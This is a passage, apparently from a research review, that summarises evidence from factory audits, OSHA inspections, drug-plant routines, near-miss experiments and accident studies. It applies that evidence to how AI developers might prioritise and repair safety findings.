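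About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. It was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

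This second result matters more for remediation than the first because the hazard itself shrank, which a factory could not have achieved with a new policy document or a more flattering audit. The result also resembles a verified fix, since someone other than the plant took the measurements, but the researchers did not trace the improvement to particular audit findings. They measured it only once, so they can't say how quickly it came or how long it lasted.

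Most of the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance, so the worst polluters mostly became cleaner without becoming compliant. A regulator who looked only at passes and failures would have missed most of the progress. Pass-or-fail results could also hide progress in an AI safeguard. One that used to miss 90 percent of forbidden requests and now misses 30 percent is much less dangerous, but it still fails a test that allows 5 percent.

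Duflo and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut off in less than 10 percent of cases where pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where it was over ten times the limit. This fits deterrence theory, which predicts that the severity of a violation matters to a firm only to the extent that it expects to be penalised for the harm. However, very high readings are also more conspicuous, and the dirtiest plants had the most pollution to remove, so either of these could also explain the pattern. The experiment can't settle which explanation is right because the researchers randomised the audit system, not the penalties.

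The experiment also can't show which part of the new system made auditors more honest, because every treated plant received all the parts. The parts probably depend on one another. A higher fee without repeat measurements might only have given auditors more profit, or more money to share with the plant. Repeat measurements would have been less effective if plants could still hire auditors known for leniency. There is some separate evidence for the accuracy bonus, because reported pollution at treated plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group when the bonus began. But the bonus started for all treated plants at once, so another change at the same time could have contributed. The Gujarat experiment is therefore good evidence that an auditor's dependence on the client can corrupt findings, but weaker evidence for any single remedy, such as paying AI evaluators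 from a common fund.

### How a lucky outcome changes judgement

An honest report may not prompt a repair if its readers find it reassuring. Near misses are especially likely to reassure people. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and lower after a failure.

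This is an example of outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its outcome instead of by what the person could have known when making it. Suppose a product manager releases the AI model from the earlier example although she knows that its safeguard misses hacking requests buried in long documents, and a criminal uses this gap to attack a hospital. Her superiors may consider the release a success if the hospital happens to have closed the hole in its network the day before, but consider the same decision reckless if it has not.

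In a second set of experiments, participants saw data on how often equipment failed and then made a risky choice. Only some of them also read a paragraph about a near miss, as Dillon and Tinsley show in an online supplement. Those who read it felt that the risk was lower and were more likely to take it. Drawing their attention to the near miss did not make them more cautious. A company's staff could likewise discuss a near miss at length and become less worried.

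Feeling safer after a near miss isn't always a mistake. Suppose a company thinks it equally likely that misuse of the gap leads to serious harm 10 percent of the time or 50 percent of the time, so its average estimate is 30 percent. Then someone misuses the gap and no harm follows. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the lower figure is correct rises from 50 percent to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 64 percent,

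and the average estimate falls to about 24 percent. The company has a legitimate reason to be slightly less worried about what happens after each misuse. But it has also learned that someone can find and use the gap, which may be a good reason to expect more attempts. The experiments mostly avoid this complication by giving both groups the same failure data, so the near miss should have had little effect on a careful estimate of the risk.

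People's response to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios that included a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a dangerous storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later danger and took greater risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to take precautions. *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, concludes from this research that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming.

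The wording of an incident report could therefore affect whether anyone acts on it. "The attempted break-in failed because the hospital had updated its network" and "The break-in would have succeeded a day earlier" may describe the same event, but the second makes the role of luck clear without exaggerating.

Tinsley and colleagues count a good outcome as a near miss only if it depended on chance. The definition used for AI findings also includes events in which a safeguard prevented the harm. The two kinds need different treatment in decisions about what to repair, because a safeguard that worked as designed is some evidence that it will work again, whereas a hospital's lucky timing is not evidence that it will be lucky again.

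These experiments come closest to testing severity directly, because they change how bad the outcome was while keeping the underlying danger the same. They suggest that a developer will label a finding as less severe if luck prevented the harm, and that a run of lucky escapes before a launch could make the next warning seem less urgent. But the participants responded to short scenarios, with little at stake and no colleagues to challenge them. The researchers also didn't vary the time between the near miss and the decision. Airlines' records of real near misses are better evidence of whether whole organisations behave this way.

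### From many factories to a few AI developers

No published experiment appears to have tested how staff or managers at AI developers rank safety findings. The nearest recent work, *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), puts AI models in the manager's position. It gives them a series of launch decisions in which a possible problem has one of four levels of severity. The model first sees a general indication of severity and may then inspect. If it inspects, it learns what the problem is and must decide whether to proceed, reduce the harm with a patch, or halt the launch. The researchers set the correct action for each level in advance.

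Human managers could take the same test with few changes, but the paper acknowledges a weakness in the design. The lower levels mostly describe losses of accuracy or quality, while the high level describes bias against a protected group, so a manager who halted the launch only at the high level might be worried about a lawsuit. A better test would vary only the size of the harm, for example by changing how many hospitals the flaw puts at risk.

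Research on people who do this work is so far qualitative. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China involved in red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail. Interviews can reveal why people ignore findings, including reasons an experimenter might not think to test, but they can't measure how much each reason matters.

The results from factories may not carry over to AI developers, partly because of differences in company size. The Californian firms had 34 employees on average. In a firm that small, the person who talks to the inspector can probably order the repair, whereas at a large AI developer the finding may have to pass through several teams and a committee first. Factory inspectors also check against written rules, and Gujarat's regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off, but few AI evaluators have such rules or enforcement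 powers.

Numbers are a more basic obstacle. Injuries are common enough to count, and there are thousands of factories, whereas only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models and the worst harms are rare. Suppose a regulator randomly divided companies into two equal groups and audited one of them. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a proportional reduction *r* in incidents at the usual 5 percent threshold, it would need roughly

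*n* = 7.84 × (2 − *r*) / *r*²

incidents in the unaudited group. This assumes that incidents occur independently and at the same underlying rate in every company. For a reduction of 9.4 percent, as in California, *n* is about 1,700. If there were ten AI developers, five in each group, and each had one serious incident a year, collecting that many would take about 340 years. Even if audits cut incidents by half, the study would need about nine years.

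An experiment inside a single developer would be more practical, because it could randomise findings instead of companies. Suppose engineers normally close 40 percent of findings within a month, and someone outside the team checks each repair. The developer could send the responsible manager an extra reminder for a randomly chosen half of the findings. Detecting an increase from 40 to 55 percent would take about 170 findings in each group, which a large company might collect within a year or two. Every finding would still go through the normal process, so nobody would have to withhold a warning or delay an urgent repair.

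None of the experiments on inspections, auditors or near misses randomised whether findings were related. A developer could test the effect of showing engineers this connection by attaching a list of earlier findings with the same cause to a random half of its reports, then checking whether engineers repaired the shared cause or only the latest symptom.

If the same engineers handle both groups of findings in such a trial, a reminder about one finding may take time away from another, a problem the factory studies mostly avoided. Engineers would then close the reminded findings faster partly by delaying the rest, and the comparison would exaggerate the benefit. To check for this, the developer could switch the reminders on and off for whole teams in randomly chosen months and count how many findings each team closed in total.

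## Statistical studies of inspected and audited firms

Regulators have inspected far more firms than researchers have studied in experiments, and they often record both whether an inspection took place and what it found. Researchers can use these records to study whether firms respond to the inspection itself, to the problems it found, or to how those problems were reported.

### The visit and the violations

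A study published in July 2026 was designed to separate the effect of a safety inspection from the effect of finding violations. It covers 9,004 American manufacturing sites from 2016 to 2020, with 32,943 yearly observations. Accident rates were about 2 percent lower in the year after an inspection by OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, whether or not the inspectors had found a violation.

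Isolated violations had no significant association with later accidents, but repeated violations over several years were associated with higher accident rates. The researchers interpret this to mean that an inspection draws attention to safety, that a single violation is a weak signal, and that repeated violations show unsafe practices have become normal at a site.

These are associations, and they could have other explanations. Poor management can cause both violations and accidents, so sites with repeated violations may have more accidents even if they respond to every violation. Suppose one factory cuts its accidents from 12 a year to 10 after several violations, while another has a steady 5 a year and no violations. The first factory has improved, but it still has twice as many accidents as the second.

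Accident rates also varied with the type of inspection. They were lower after planned inspections and after referrals, which usually come from another inspector, but not after inspections that followed a complaint. If any visit were enough to make managers think about safety, complaint inspections should help too. Perhaps workers complain when a site is getting worse, which would hide a benefit, or managers may treat a complaint as a dispute with one employee. The associations alone can't show which explanation is right.

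Older research found that the effect of an inspection depends heavily on whether it leads to a penalty. *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?*, a panel analysis of 6,842 large manufacturing plants between 1979 and 1985, estimates that injuries fell by 22 percent over the few years after an inspection with a penalty. Inspections without penalties appeared to have no effect. Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2012), in *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections on manufacturing injury*, found the same pattern at single-site firms in Pennsylvania from 1998 to 2005. Injuries fell by an average of 19 to 24 percent a year in the two years after an inspection with a penalty, while inspections without penalties had no such effect.

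Inspectors mostly fine firms for serious violations, so it is hard to tell whether fines have an effect that findings alone don't. Mendeloff and Gray (2005), in *Inside the Black Box*, got very similar results whether they looked at penalties or at citations for serious violations, because the two nearly always came together. Managers may therefore have responded to the fine, as deterrence theory predicts, or to learning that their factory was dangerous. The same overlap might explain part of the disagreement with the 2026 study, which looked at violations. If many of those were minor, a response to the serious ones could be hard to see.

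The estimates also vary by period and firm size. Gray and Mendeloff found that the effect of inspections had declined over time in nearly every group they examined, and could not explain why. Later figures from Haviland and colleagues suggest that it then recovered. They found no effect at workplaces with more than 250 employees, which weakens the case for applying the result to large AI developers. However, the plants in the 1979–1985 analysis were also large, and inspections did have an effect there.

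### Repairs beyond the cited problem

The randomised inspections did not show whether firms fixed only the cited hazards or became more careful in general. Mendeloff and Gray tested this by looking at which types of injury became less common. If firms fix only what inspectors cite, citations for missing machine guards should reduce only injuries from machines. If managers become more attentive in general, injuries that no OSHA standard covers should also become rarer.

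The main analysis used 23,395 yearly observations of factories with fewer than 250 workers, from 1992 to 1998. The table gives the estimated fall in each type of injury over the four years after an inspection with a penalty, counting only injuries serious enough to keep someone off work.

| Type of injury | Closely related to OSHA standards? | Estimated fall over four years | Distinguishable from no effect? |
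|---|---|---|---|
| Struck by an object | Yes | 2.4% | No |
| Caught in machinery or between objects | Yes | 2.8% | No |
| Fall to a lower level | Yes | None | No |
| Eye abrasion | Yes | 3.6% | Only at the 10 percent level |
| Harmful exposure | Yes | 4.0% | Only at the 10 percent level |
| Exertion, such as lifting | No | 10.4% | Yes, at the 5 percent level |
| Striking against an object | No | 6.4% | Yes, at the 5 percent level |
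| Fall on the same level | No | 1.2% | No |

The largest fall was in exertion injuries, for which OSHA had no formal standard. Mendeloff and Gray take this as support for the view that inspections draw managers' attention to safety in general. The fall is also an example of spillover. However, the difference between the related and unrelated groups as a whole could be due to chance, so the results do not show that spillover was larger than the direct effect.

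The fall in exertion injuries may have another explanation. If an employer gives a worker with a strained back light duties instead of time off, these figures leave the injury out. Across American manufacturing, exertion injuries that kept people off work fell by 34 percent between 1992 and 1998, while crushing injuries rose by 3 percent, which suggests that some workers with strains were being given light duties instead. Mendeloff and Gray found only weak evidence that penalties encouraged this, but could not rule it out. *What kinds of injuries do OSHA inspections prevent?* (Haviland, Burns and colleagues, 2010) also found that inspections with penalties in Pennsylvania affected injuries unrelated to the standards. It too counted injuries that kept people off work, so the same doubt may apply.

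The evidence that citations directly reduce injuries varies by type of citation. After inspectors cited a factory for failing to provide protective equipment such as goggles and gloves, eye abrasions and injuries from being caught in machinery or between objects each fell by about 25 percent over four years. Citations for missing machine guards had no detectable effect on machine injuries but were associated with fewer falls from heights, which is hard to explain as a direct effect.

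Some of these results are probably due to chance. Mendeloff and Gray compared five kinds of citation with eight kinds of injury, which makes 40 tests. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about two would look significant even if citations had no effect, and three of them did look significant. The result for eye injuries is much too strong to dismiss as chance, and Haviland and colleagues again found that citations for protective equipment prevented the most injuries. Goggles are cheap and a manager can hand them out the same day, so the problems cited may have been easy to fix.

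Fan, Yeung and colleagues (2022) counted later violations instead of injuries in *Safety regulation enforcement and production safety*, and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They followed 2,965 publicly listed American manufacturers, 694 of which had at least one violation between 2000 and 2014. A violation counted as a repeat if OSHA had already cited the firm for breaking the same clause, generally within the past three years.

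Each additional past violation was associated with 7 percent fewer repeat violations of the same clause relative to the average, but 3 percent more violations of other clauses. Since violations of other clauses were far more common, the total rose by 2 percent. Fan and colleagues suggest that firms make quick fixes for the violated clause without looking for related problems. Both problemistic search and symbolic compliance predict this pattern.

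But a chronically unsafe firm would tend to have many past and future violations, even if it learned something from each. Fan and colleagues controlled for the number of inspections, firm size, profits, industry and other differences, and used another statistical method to reduce the influence of unmeasured differences. This makes the narrow-repair explanation more plausible but doesn't rule out chronic unsafety as the explanation.

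The pattern was weaker at firms that had paid larger fines. Fan and colleagues estimate that it would reverse, with past violations leading to fewer later ones, if the average fine exceeded $10,828. The average in their sample was about $1,700, so the estimate depends on what happened at a minority of firms. The pattern was also more favourable at firms certified to OHSAS 18001, a safety management standard that requires periodic outside audits. Because certification is voluntary, the firms that sought it may already have been better at learning from mistakes. The 2026 researchers, by contrast, suggest that regulators may do more good by inspecting more sites than by raising penalties.

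The evidence of wide improvement and of narrow repair may be compatible. A factory that teaches people to lift safely will have fewer injuries but not fewer violations, because no standard covers lifting. The studies also used different units of analysis. Mendeloff and Gray compared injuries at individual sites, while Fan and colleagues added up violations across all of a company's facilities, assuming that each facility could learn of violations at the others. If one factory makes a thorough repair and the company's other factories do nothing, that site improves while the company continues to break rules elsewhere.

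An AI developer could have the same problem. Engineers who find that a safeguard scans only the opening pages of a document might check the rest of that safeguard carefully, while the team responsible for another product never hears about the flaw.

### How compliance decays between inspections

Even a thorough response may not last. *Decay, shock, and renewal* (Anand, Gray and Siemsen, 2012) used US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspection records to study drug plants around the world. These plants keep drug quality consistent through routines, which staff must follow the same way each time. The study found that adherence to these routines tended to decay, that the decay was widespread, and that FDA inspections halted it.

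A routine can lapse without anyone deciding to abandon it. Suppose a technician must check a scale before weighing each batch. The scale is accurate every time, so after some months she checks it only in the mornings, and later only when something looks wrong. The University of Illinois News Bureau, describing the research, reports that this kind of drift is widespread even where consistent products are critical and regulation is strict.

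According to a summary by the Carlson School (2014), the business school where Siemsen worked, an inspection renews attention to the routines, but the improvement then tends to fade. Being bought by a healthier company can also restore good practice, and Anand suggests in *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread* (2012) that the buyer may bring better quality control systems. This change in structure and knowledge might last longer than the attention that follows an inspection.

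A published correction to the paper gives a glimpse of how the researchers modelled time. In Anand, Gray and Siemsen's *Erratum*, which changes the sign of one estimate, the measure is the natural logarithm of the time since the last inspection. On that scale every doubling counts equally, because

ln(2*t*) − ln(*t*) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

for any time *t*. Going from six months to a year since the last inspection therefore has the same estimated effect as going from two years to four. The model assumes that any decay is fastest soon after the inspectors leave and gradually slows down. If that assumption is right, a check after three months would catch more of the slippage than its early date suggests.

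Inspection records show a plant's condition only on inspection days, so researchers have to infer changes between visits by comparing inspections after shorter and longer gaps. If the FDA waits longest to reinspect the plants it trusts, plants with long gaps will be unusually good, and the comparison will understate the true rate of decay. Plants also differed significantly in how much they decayed, so an average rate would be a poor guide to any one plant.

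Fan and colleagues found a similar decline. Violations from the previous year had the clearest association with fewer repeat violations, and the association was weaker for violations two to five years old. This is consistent with attention decay, but staff turnover and equipment changes would also make old lessons less useful.

A firm's earlier experience of inspection may matter, as well as the time that has passed. *Are OSHA Health Inspections Effective?* examines visits to manufacturing plants from 1972 to 1983, OSHA's first 12 years of enforcement. Both citations and violations of the limits on workers' exposure to harmful substances decreased with additional inspections, but the first inspection had the strongest effect. Novelty could explain this, since managers probably take a first inspection more seriously than later ones. An equally plausible explanation is that the first visit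 led to the easy repairs and left the hard ones.

These results concern routines that people have to keep up, so they apply to only some repairs at an AI developer. A code change that makes a safeguard read whole documents doesn't depend on anyone's memory. An instruction that staff must review every alert from the safeguard within a day is much more like a drug plant's routine. If an audit confirms both in July, by December it is weaker evidence that staff still review alerts on time than that the code change is still in place.

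### Where a recommendation appears in a list

Inspectors and auditors usually deliver several findings together. The best evidence that the order of findings matters comes from energy use. *Energy Efficiency in Small and Medium-Sized Manufacturing Firms* (Muthulingam, Corbett and colleagues, 2013) analysed more than 100,000 energy-saving recommendations that a US Department of Energy programme had made to over 13,000 firms. Firms were more likely to adopt a recommendation that appeared early in the list, and the recommendation's characteristics did not fully account for this.

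The study finds evidence that anchoring, the tendency to judge later options against the first one, may be part of the reason. For example, a manager who would gladly accept a recommendation that saves $4,000 a year if it came alone may think it hardly worth the trouble when the first recommendation saves $20,000. Firms also adopted more of the recommendations that needed little effort from managers.

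The number of recommendations, however, had no influence on adoption. This counts against a simple version of the attention-based view, in which a longer list leaves less attention for each item. Perhaps managers dealt with the recommendations one at a time over several months, or gave the list to an engineer who had time for all of it. The result is a reason to doubt that auditors should leave out minor findings so that managers notice the serious ones, since putting the serious ones first may be enough.

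Unlike energy recommendations, which save the firm money and which it is free to ignore, safety findings often cost money to repair, and an auditor or regulator may insist on the repair. An assessor may also list the most promising ideas first for reasons that don't appear in the records, in which case an effect of quality would be mistaken for an effect of position. An AI developer could test whether position itself matters with little effort by asking its auditors to randomise the order of findings with the same severity rating, then comparing how many from the top and the bottom of the list its engineers had repaired.

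### Whether audit scores predict harm

Some audits reduce their findings to a score, which managers can use to decide whether a site needs attention. Robson, Ibrahim and colleagues (2017), in *Developing leading indicators from OHS management audit data*, tested such scores in Ontario, Canada. The audit had 122 items covering 17 elements of safety management. The researchers compared the scores of 1,240 firms, audited once or twice between 2007 and 2010, with the firms' later workers' compensation claims.

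The audit scores generally did not predict injury claims. The items within each element did agree closely with one another, which is another common standard for a well-designed audit. This consistency shows that the items measure the same thing, but not that what they measure is closely related to injuries. A firm with excellent documents might score well on every item about documents and still have dangerous machinery.

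Audit scores could also fail to predict later claims because the audits worked. Suppose a firm that scores 40 out of 100 would normally have ten claims the next year, while a similar firm that scores 80 would have five. If the audit leads the weaker firm to halve its claims, both will have five, and the scores will appear to predict nothing even though they were accurate at the time of the audit. Small firms may also have too few claims to reveal a modest relationship. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know which firms had acted on their audits.

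Robson and colleagues advise caution in using audit scores as early warnings unless data show that they work. This advice applies even more strongly to AI developers, because serious AI incidents are rarer than workplace injuries and so offer fewer chances to discover that a score predicts little.

### Recognising a problem and having the means to fix it

Nuclear power plants are closer to AI developers in some respects. There are few of them, the worst accidents are rare, and the regulator has to rely on warning signs. A draft report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, completed in October 1992, asked why some plants improved and others did not. Nichols, Marcus and colleagues (1992), in *Organizational Factors Influencing Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants*, combined the behavioural theory of Cyert and March with an economic account of what firms can afford. In their theory, a plant's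 past performance continues unless four things happen:

- Someone recognises the problem, which the researchers measured by the regulator's violations and ratings.
- The company has money available.
- It spends that money on solving the problem.
- Other business ventures do not distract it.

The study had complete data for 58 plants. It tested whether conditions in the preceding years predicted each plant's safety in 1987 and 1988, using measures such as emergency shutdowns, safety system failures and radiation exposure.

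Past performance was the most consistent predictor. For some measures it was the only reliable one, while for others the regulator's findings, the company's finances or its spending also helped. The researchers describe plants as being in "beneficent or vicious cycles" that are hard to leave. A profitable, well-run plant can afford to prevent problems, while a plant in trouble has less money to deal with them.

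The results offer some support for the view that attention and capacity are both necessary. But the researchers tried many possible predictors on only 58 plants, which makes it easy to find patterns due to chance. When they repeated the analysis with later data, the overall models mostly held up, but the importance of individual factors changed. Nichols and colleagues warn that their results cannot predict when a particular plant will have trouble.

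To see how plants learn from problems, the team also conducted 89 interviews at seven sites and reviewed the regulator's diagnostic reports. They advised the regulator to assess whether a plant's organisation could get technical resources to where they were needed and set priorities among competing demands, as well as how many resources it had. For an AI developer, the equivalent question is who can move an engineer from work on the next launch to fixing an open audit finding, and how quickly.

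### Inspectors choose whom to inspect

The firms that inspectors visit differ from those they don't. This complicates inspection studies, though randomised ones largely avoid the problem. The return to normal after a bad year makes inspections look helpful, but inspectors also tend to visit dangerous sites, which makes inspections look harmful in a simple comparison. Studies of audit scores and recommendations cover only firms that had an audit or assessment, so selection is a problem mainly when someone applies the results to other firms.

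| Study | What the researchers did about selection | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The 2026 inspection study | Followed sites over several years and separated planned, referral and complaint inspections | A site may be changing for reasons that also led to the inspection |
| Mendeloff and Gray | Measured changes in injuries at each site and left out inspections that followed accidents | Many inspections in the sample followed complaints, perhaps after a bad year |
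| Fan and colleagues | Related violations to those of earlier years and controlled for the number of inspections | Lasting differences in management may affect both past and future violations |
| Anand and colleagues | Compared inspections of drug plants over time | The time between visits may depend on how much the regulator trusts a plant |
| Nichols and colleagues | Used all privately owned plants with complete data and allowed for past performance | The regulator may find more violations where it already expects trouble |

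A more convincing approach uses the agency's own selection rule. Under one OSHA programme, a site went on the main inspection list if its injury rate was above a cutoff. Sites just above and just below the cutoff were nearly alike, but those just above were about 23 percentage points more likely to be inspected under the programme. Researchers estimated the effect of an inspection by dividing the difference in later injuries by the difference in inspection rates. In one version of the analysis, an inspection prevented about 1.8 cases a year per 100 full-time workers, or 20 percent. The difference in later injuries between the two groups was therefore only about 0.4 cases a year per 100 full-time workers (0.23 × 1.8).

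These figures include both injuries that led to time off and those that led to light duties or a transfer, so employers could not have produced the fall by moving injuries between those categories. But the estimate applies only to sites near the cutoff and provides little evidence about very safe or very dangerous ones.

There are too few AI developers for a regulator's cutoff to support such a comparison, but a cutoff within one company might. Suppose a developer scores the severity of every finding from 0 to 10 and sends those that score 7 or more to the committee that approves releases. Findings that score 6.9 and 7.1 are about equally dangerous, but only the latter reach the committee. If engineers fix many more of the findings just above the cutoff than just below it, the committee's attention is probably the cause. The comparison would fail if staff knew the rule and lowered scores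 to keep findings from the committee, which would produce an unusually large number of findings just below 7.

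## Statistical studies of accidents and serious errors

A violation found by an inspector describes harm that might happen. After an accident, the danger is much harder to doubt, and researchers can use the firm's records to see what it did next, how long the response lasted, and whether the response depended on the accident's cause.

### How drug companies learn and forget

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, argue that firms alternate between focusing on safety and focusing on other goals. In their theory, a serious error shifts a firm's focus toward safety and away from innovation and efficiency. This effect weakens over time, and the firm's renewed focus on other activities leads to the next error. They developed the theory from NASA's two space shuttle disasters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and tested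 it on every pharmaceutical firm that introduced an approved drug in the United States from 1997 to 2004.

Serious errors by drug firms included those that led a firm to withdraw a drug for safety reasons, the FDA to refuse to approve a new one, or a drug's label to gain a new boxed warning, the most prominent kind. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* reports that 48 of the 146 firms had at least one serious error. The researchers measured a firm's focus on safety by its drug testing and its scientific articles about new clinical trials, and its focus on innovation by its patent applications. After a serious error, firms tested and published more and applied for significantly fewer patents. Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn* reports that both changes faded with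 time.

Polidoro says that no data point in the sample supported the idea that a company can be equally good at two competing goals. But clinical trials and the search for new drugs may draw on the same budget and scientists, so limited capacity might have forced firms to choose between them even if their managers paid attention to both.

The fading could also occur because the repair is complete. A company whose drug the FDA has refused may run extra trials to answer the agency's objections, and those trials eventually end. Its testing would rise and then fall even if it had done everything necessary and forgotten nothing. A pause and restart at an AI developer would be ambiguous for the same reason. The theory's link between a return to innovation and later errors is harder to explain this way, but it could arise because a firm that develops more new drugs has more drugs that can go wrong.

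UT Austin News lists several reasons why firms forget, including staff turnover, reorganisation, new executives, investor pressure, and complacency after a long period without serious errors. But the media, lobby groups and government agencies press firms to stay careful, especially after a catastrophe.

Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*, turned the theory into a simulation. It uses no new data, so it can't confirm that firms behave this way, but it makes the mechanism explicit. A firm's safety knowledge *K* moves gradually toward its current attention to safety *S*:

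change in *K* per month = (*S* − *K*) / *T*.

Here *T* is the time the firm takes to learn when attention exceeds knowledge, and the time it takes to forget when attention has fallen below knowledge. The monthly chance of a serious error depends on how far knowledge is above or below a threshold χ. Their formula simplifies to

chance of error = γ / (1 + e^(*p*(*K* − χ))),

where γ is the highest possible chance and *p* determines how sharply the chance changes near the threshold.

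Suppose γ is 10 percent and *p* is 1. A firm whose knowledge is two units above the threshold has about a 1.2 percent chance of a serious error each month. If it forgets enough to fall back to the threshold, the chance roughly quadruples, to 5 percent. The firm still has a 54 percent chance (0.95 to the power of 12) of getting through the next year without a serious error, so its managers could easily conclude that relaxing had been safe.

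In Liu and Triantis's simulations, firms that emphasised safety had fewer errors and therefore learned less from failure. They also found that how long a firm takes to respond to an error affects how well it learns in later cycles.

### What keeps a failure in mind

In *Change at Last, but When Does Change Last*, Madsen and Desai (2024) point out that earlier research looked at competing events that draw attention away from a failure. They looked instead for conditions that bring attention back. They theorize that employees stay alert to a past failure if they think related problems exist elsewhere in the firm, because this belief reminds them of the failure when their attention begins to drift.

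The results supported their hypotheses about three such conditions:

- The failure was complex.
- The firm was culpable.
- The firm still used routines related to those involved in the failure.

The running example of an AI safeguard that misses hacking requests buried in long documents shows why each might matter. If the gap came from an interaction between several programs, engineers have reason to suspect that the same programs interact badly elsewhere. If the company designed the safeguard itself, it can't blame a supplier. If other products scan documents the same way, the engineers who maintain those products will be reminded of the failure in their ordinary work.

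The third condition creates a problem for remediation. If the company replaces the faulty safeguard with an entirely new one, the hazard is gone, but so is the reminder, because nobody works with the old method anymore. Two years later, a different team might build another filter that reads only the opening pages. The company could prevent this by turning the lesson into a permanent test that every new filter must pass.

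This is probably the closest test of relatedness in the research on accidents, but it concerns how one failure relates to the firm's continuing work, so it doesn't establish that a firm fixes a second finding faster because it resembles the first. Each condition could also help a firm retain a lesson without anyone keeping the failure in mind. Culpable firms may face lawsuits for years, complex failures may take longer to repair, and staff who use a routine daily get regular practice in the corrected version.

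Madsen and Desai had earlier found that organisations that launch satellites, rockets and shuttles learned more from failure than from success, and lost knowledge gained from success more quickly, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). Knowledge gained from failure can still fade, but more slowly. Failed launches are hard to conceal, so this result may not apply to a problem that only a few employees know about.

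### When the cause is a person

A firm's explanation of a failure can draw its attention away from other dangers. *Driven to Distraction* (Park, Lehman and Ramanujam, 2023) examined accident reports that American natural gas pipeline operators filed with the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration from 2002 to 2012. After failures caused by human error, operators had fewer failures of that kind but more from other causes. Operators paid less attention to failures from other causes and learned less from them.

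To explain this, the researchers argue that people simplify what happened so they can learn from it, and that human error makes a compelling simple story. A manager who reads that a worker opened the wrong valve can picture the mistake and order more training. The manager then has less attention for corrosion, which no single person caused.

The side effect could outweigh the benefit because human error accounts for a small share of failures. PHMSA's *Fact Sheet* on incorrect operation says that incorrect operation is not among the more prevalent causes. Suppose an operator would normally have 2 failures from human error and 18 from other causes over ten years. If extra training halves the failures from human error but distraction increases the others by 10 percent, the operator prevents 1 failure and has 1.8 more. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a firm judging a repair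 should count all its failures, including types it wasn't trying to prevent.

Changes in how operators classify accidents could produce a similar pattern. An operator that has just retrained its staff may be reluctant to blame them again and might attribute the next ambiguous accident to a faulty valve. Recorded human errors would then fall and other recorded failures would rise without any change in the pipeline. *Driven to Distraction* supports its attention-based explanation with text analysis of the reports, simulations and a supplementary study. The text analysis is the least independent of these checks because the operators wrote the reports for their regulator.

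Evidence from product recalls appears to support the opposite conclusion. Anand and Mukherjee (2024), in *Learning from Failures*, distinguish slip-ups, in which a firm fails to follow its own procedures, from failures caused by gaps in its knowledge, such as flawed designs. Firms learned more from the design failures. Mukherjee told the University of Illinois News Bureau that slip-ups may not motivate firms to improve, or may be harder to reduce. Firms that held more patents and spent more on research learned more from design recalls.

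The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because slip-ups and human errors are different categories. An engineer who misjudges a design has made a human error, but the recall study could count the result as a gap in knowledge. The industries also have different remedies. A pipeline company can forbid anyone to open a valve alone, whereas a manufacturer with hundreds of small procedures may have no single rule to change.

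Vinit Desai studied deaths from heart bypass surgery in more than 115 Californian hospitals. CU Denver Business School's *Study by Associate Professor of Management Vinit Desai Published in Foremost Management* (2015) reports that death rates improved most where the deaths were spread across several surgeons' patients instead of concentrated among a few surgeons'. One possible explanation is that when no surgeon stands out, a hospital has to examine how it handles the surgery as a whole. Another is that deaths spread across surgeons are more likely to share a cause, such as poor care after surgery, so one change helps everyone's patients.

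This does not contradict Madsen and Desai's result on culpability. A company can accept that it was at fault as an organisation without blaming any one employee. In the running example, a separate report describes an administrator who switched the safeguard off for one group of customers. The company could retrain the administrator and close the finding, or it could ask why one person could switch off a safeguard unnoticed. The second response is more likely to prevent another administrator from causing the same failure.

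### When many problems arrive together

Developers often receive findings in batches, when an outside test ends or an incident prompts a wider review. The best evidence on how a burst of problems affects the response comes from *Competition and Beyond* (Sullivan, 2010), a study of how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made airline safety rules. Accidents and incidents from 1983 to 2000 revealed problems with people, such as pilots' mistakes, and problems with aircraft. Because every proposed rule has a docket number, Sullivan could follow each one from proposal to completion.

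New problems had different effects at the two stages. When the agency was deciding which rules to propose, types of problem competed for attention, and the type with the most problems got the most. Once rules had been proposed, the total flow of new problems created a sense of urgency, and the agency completed more rules. HKUST, where the researcher worked, reports that additional problems raised the likelihood of completing a rule by 4.4 percent. If that increase is proportional, the effect is modest, raising a 20 percent chance of completion to about 21 percent.

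When problems were urgent, the agency directed its attention toward simpler rules, such as those involving fewer interest groups, rather than the most important ones. A rule's importance had no significant relationship with its completion. New problems had a stronger effect when the airline industry was performing badly. Sullivan suggests that an agency has more need to reassure the public at such times, and that moving faster may or may not solve the real problems.

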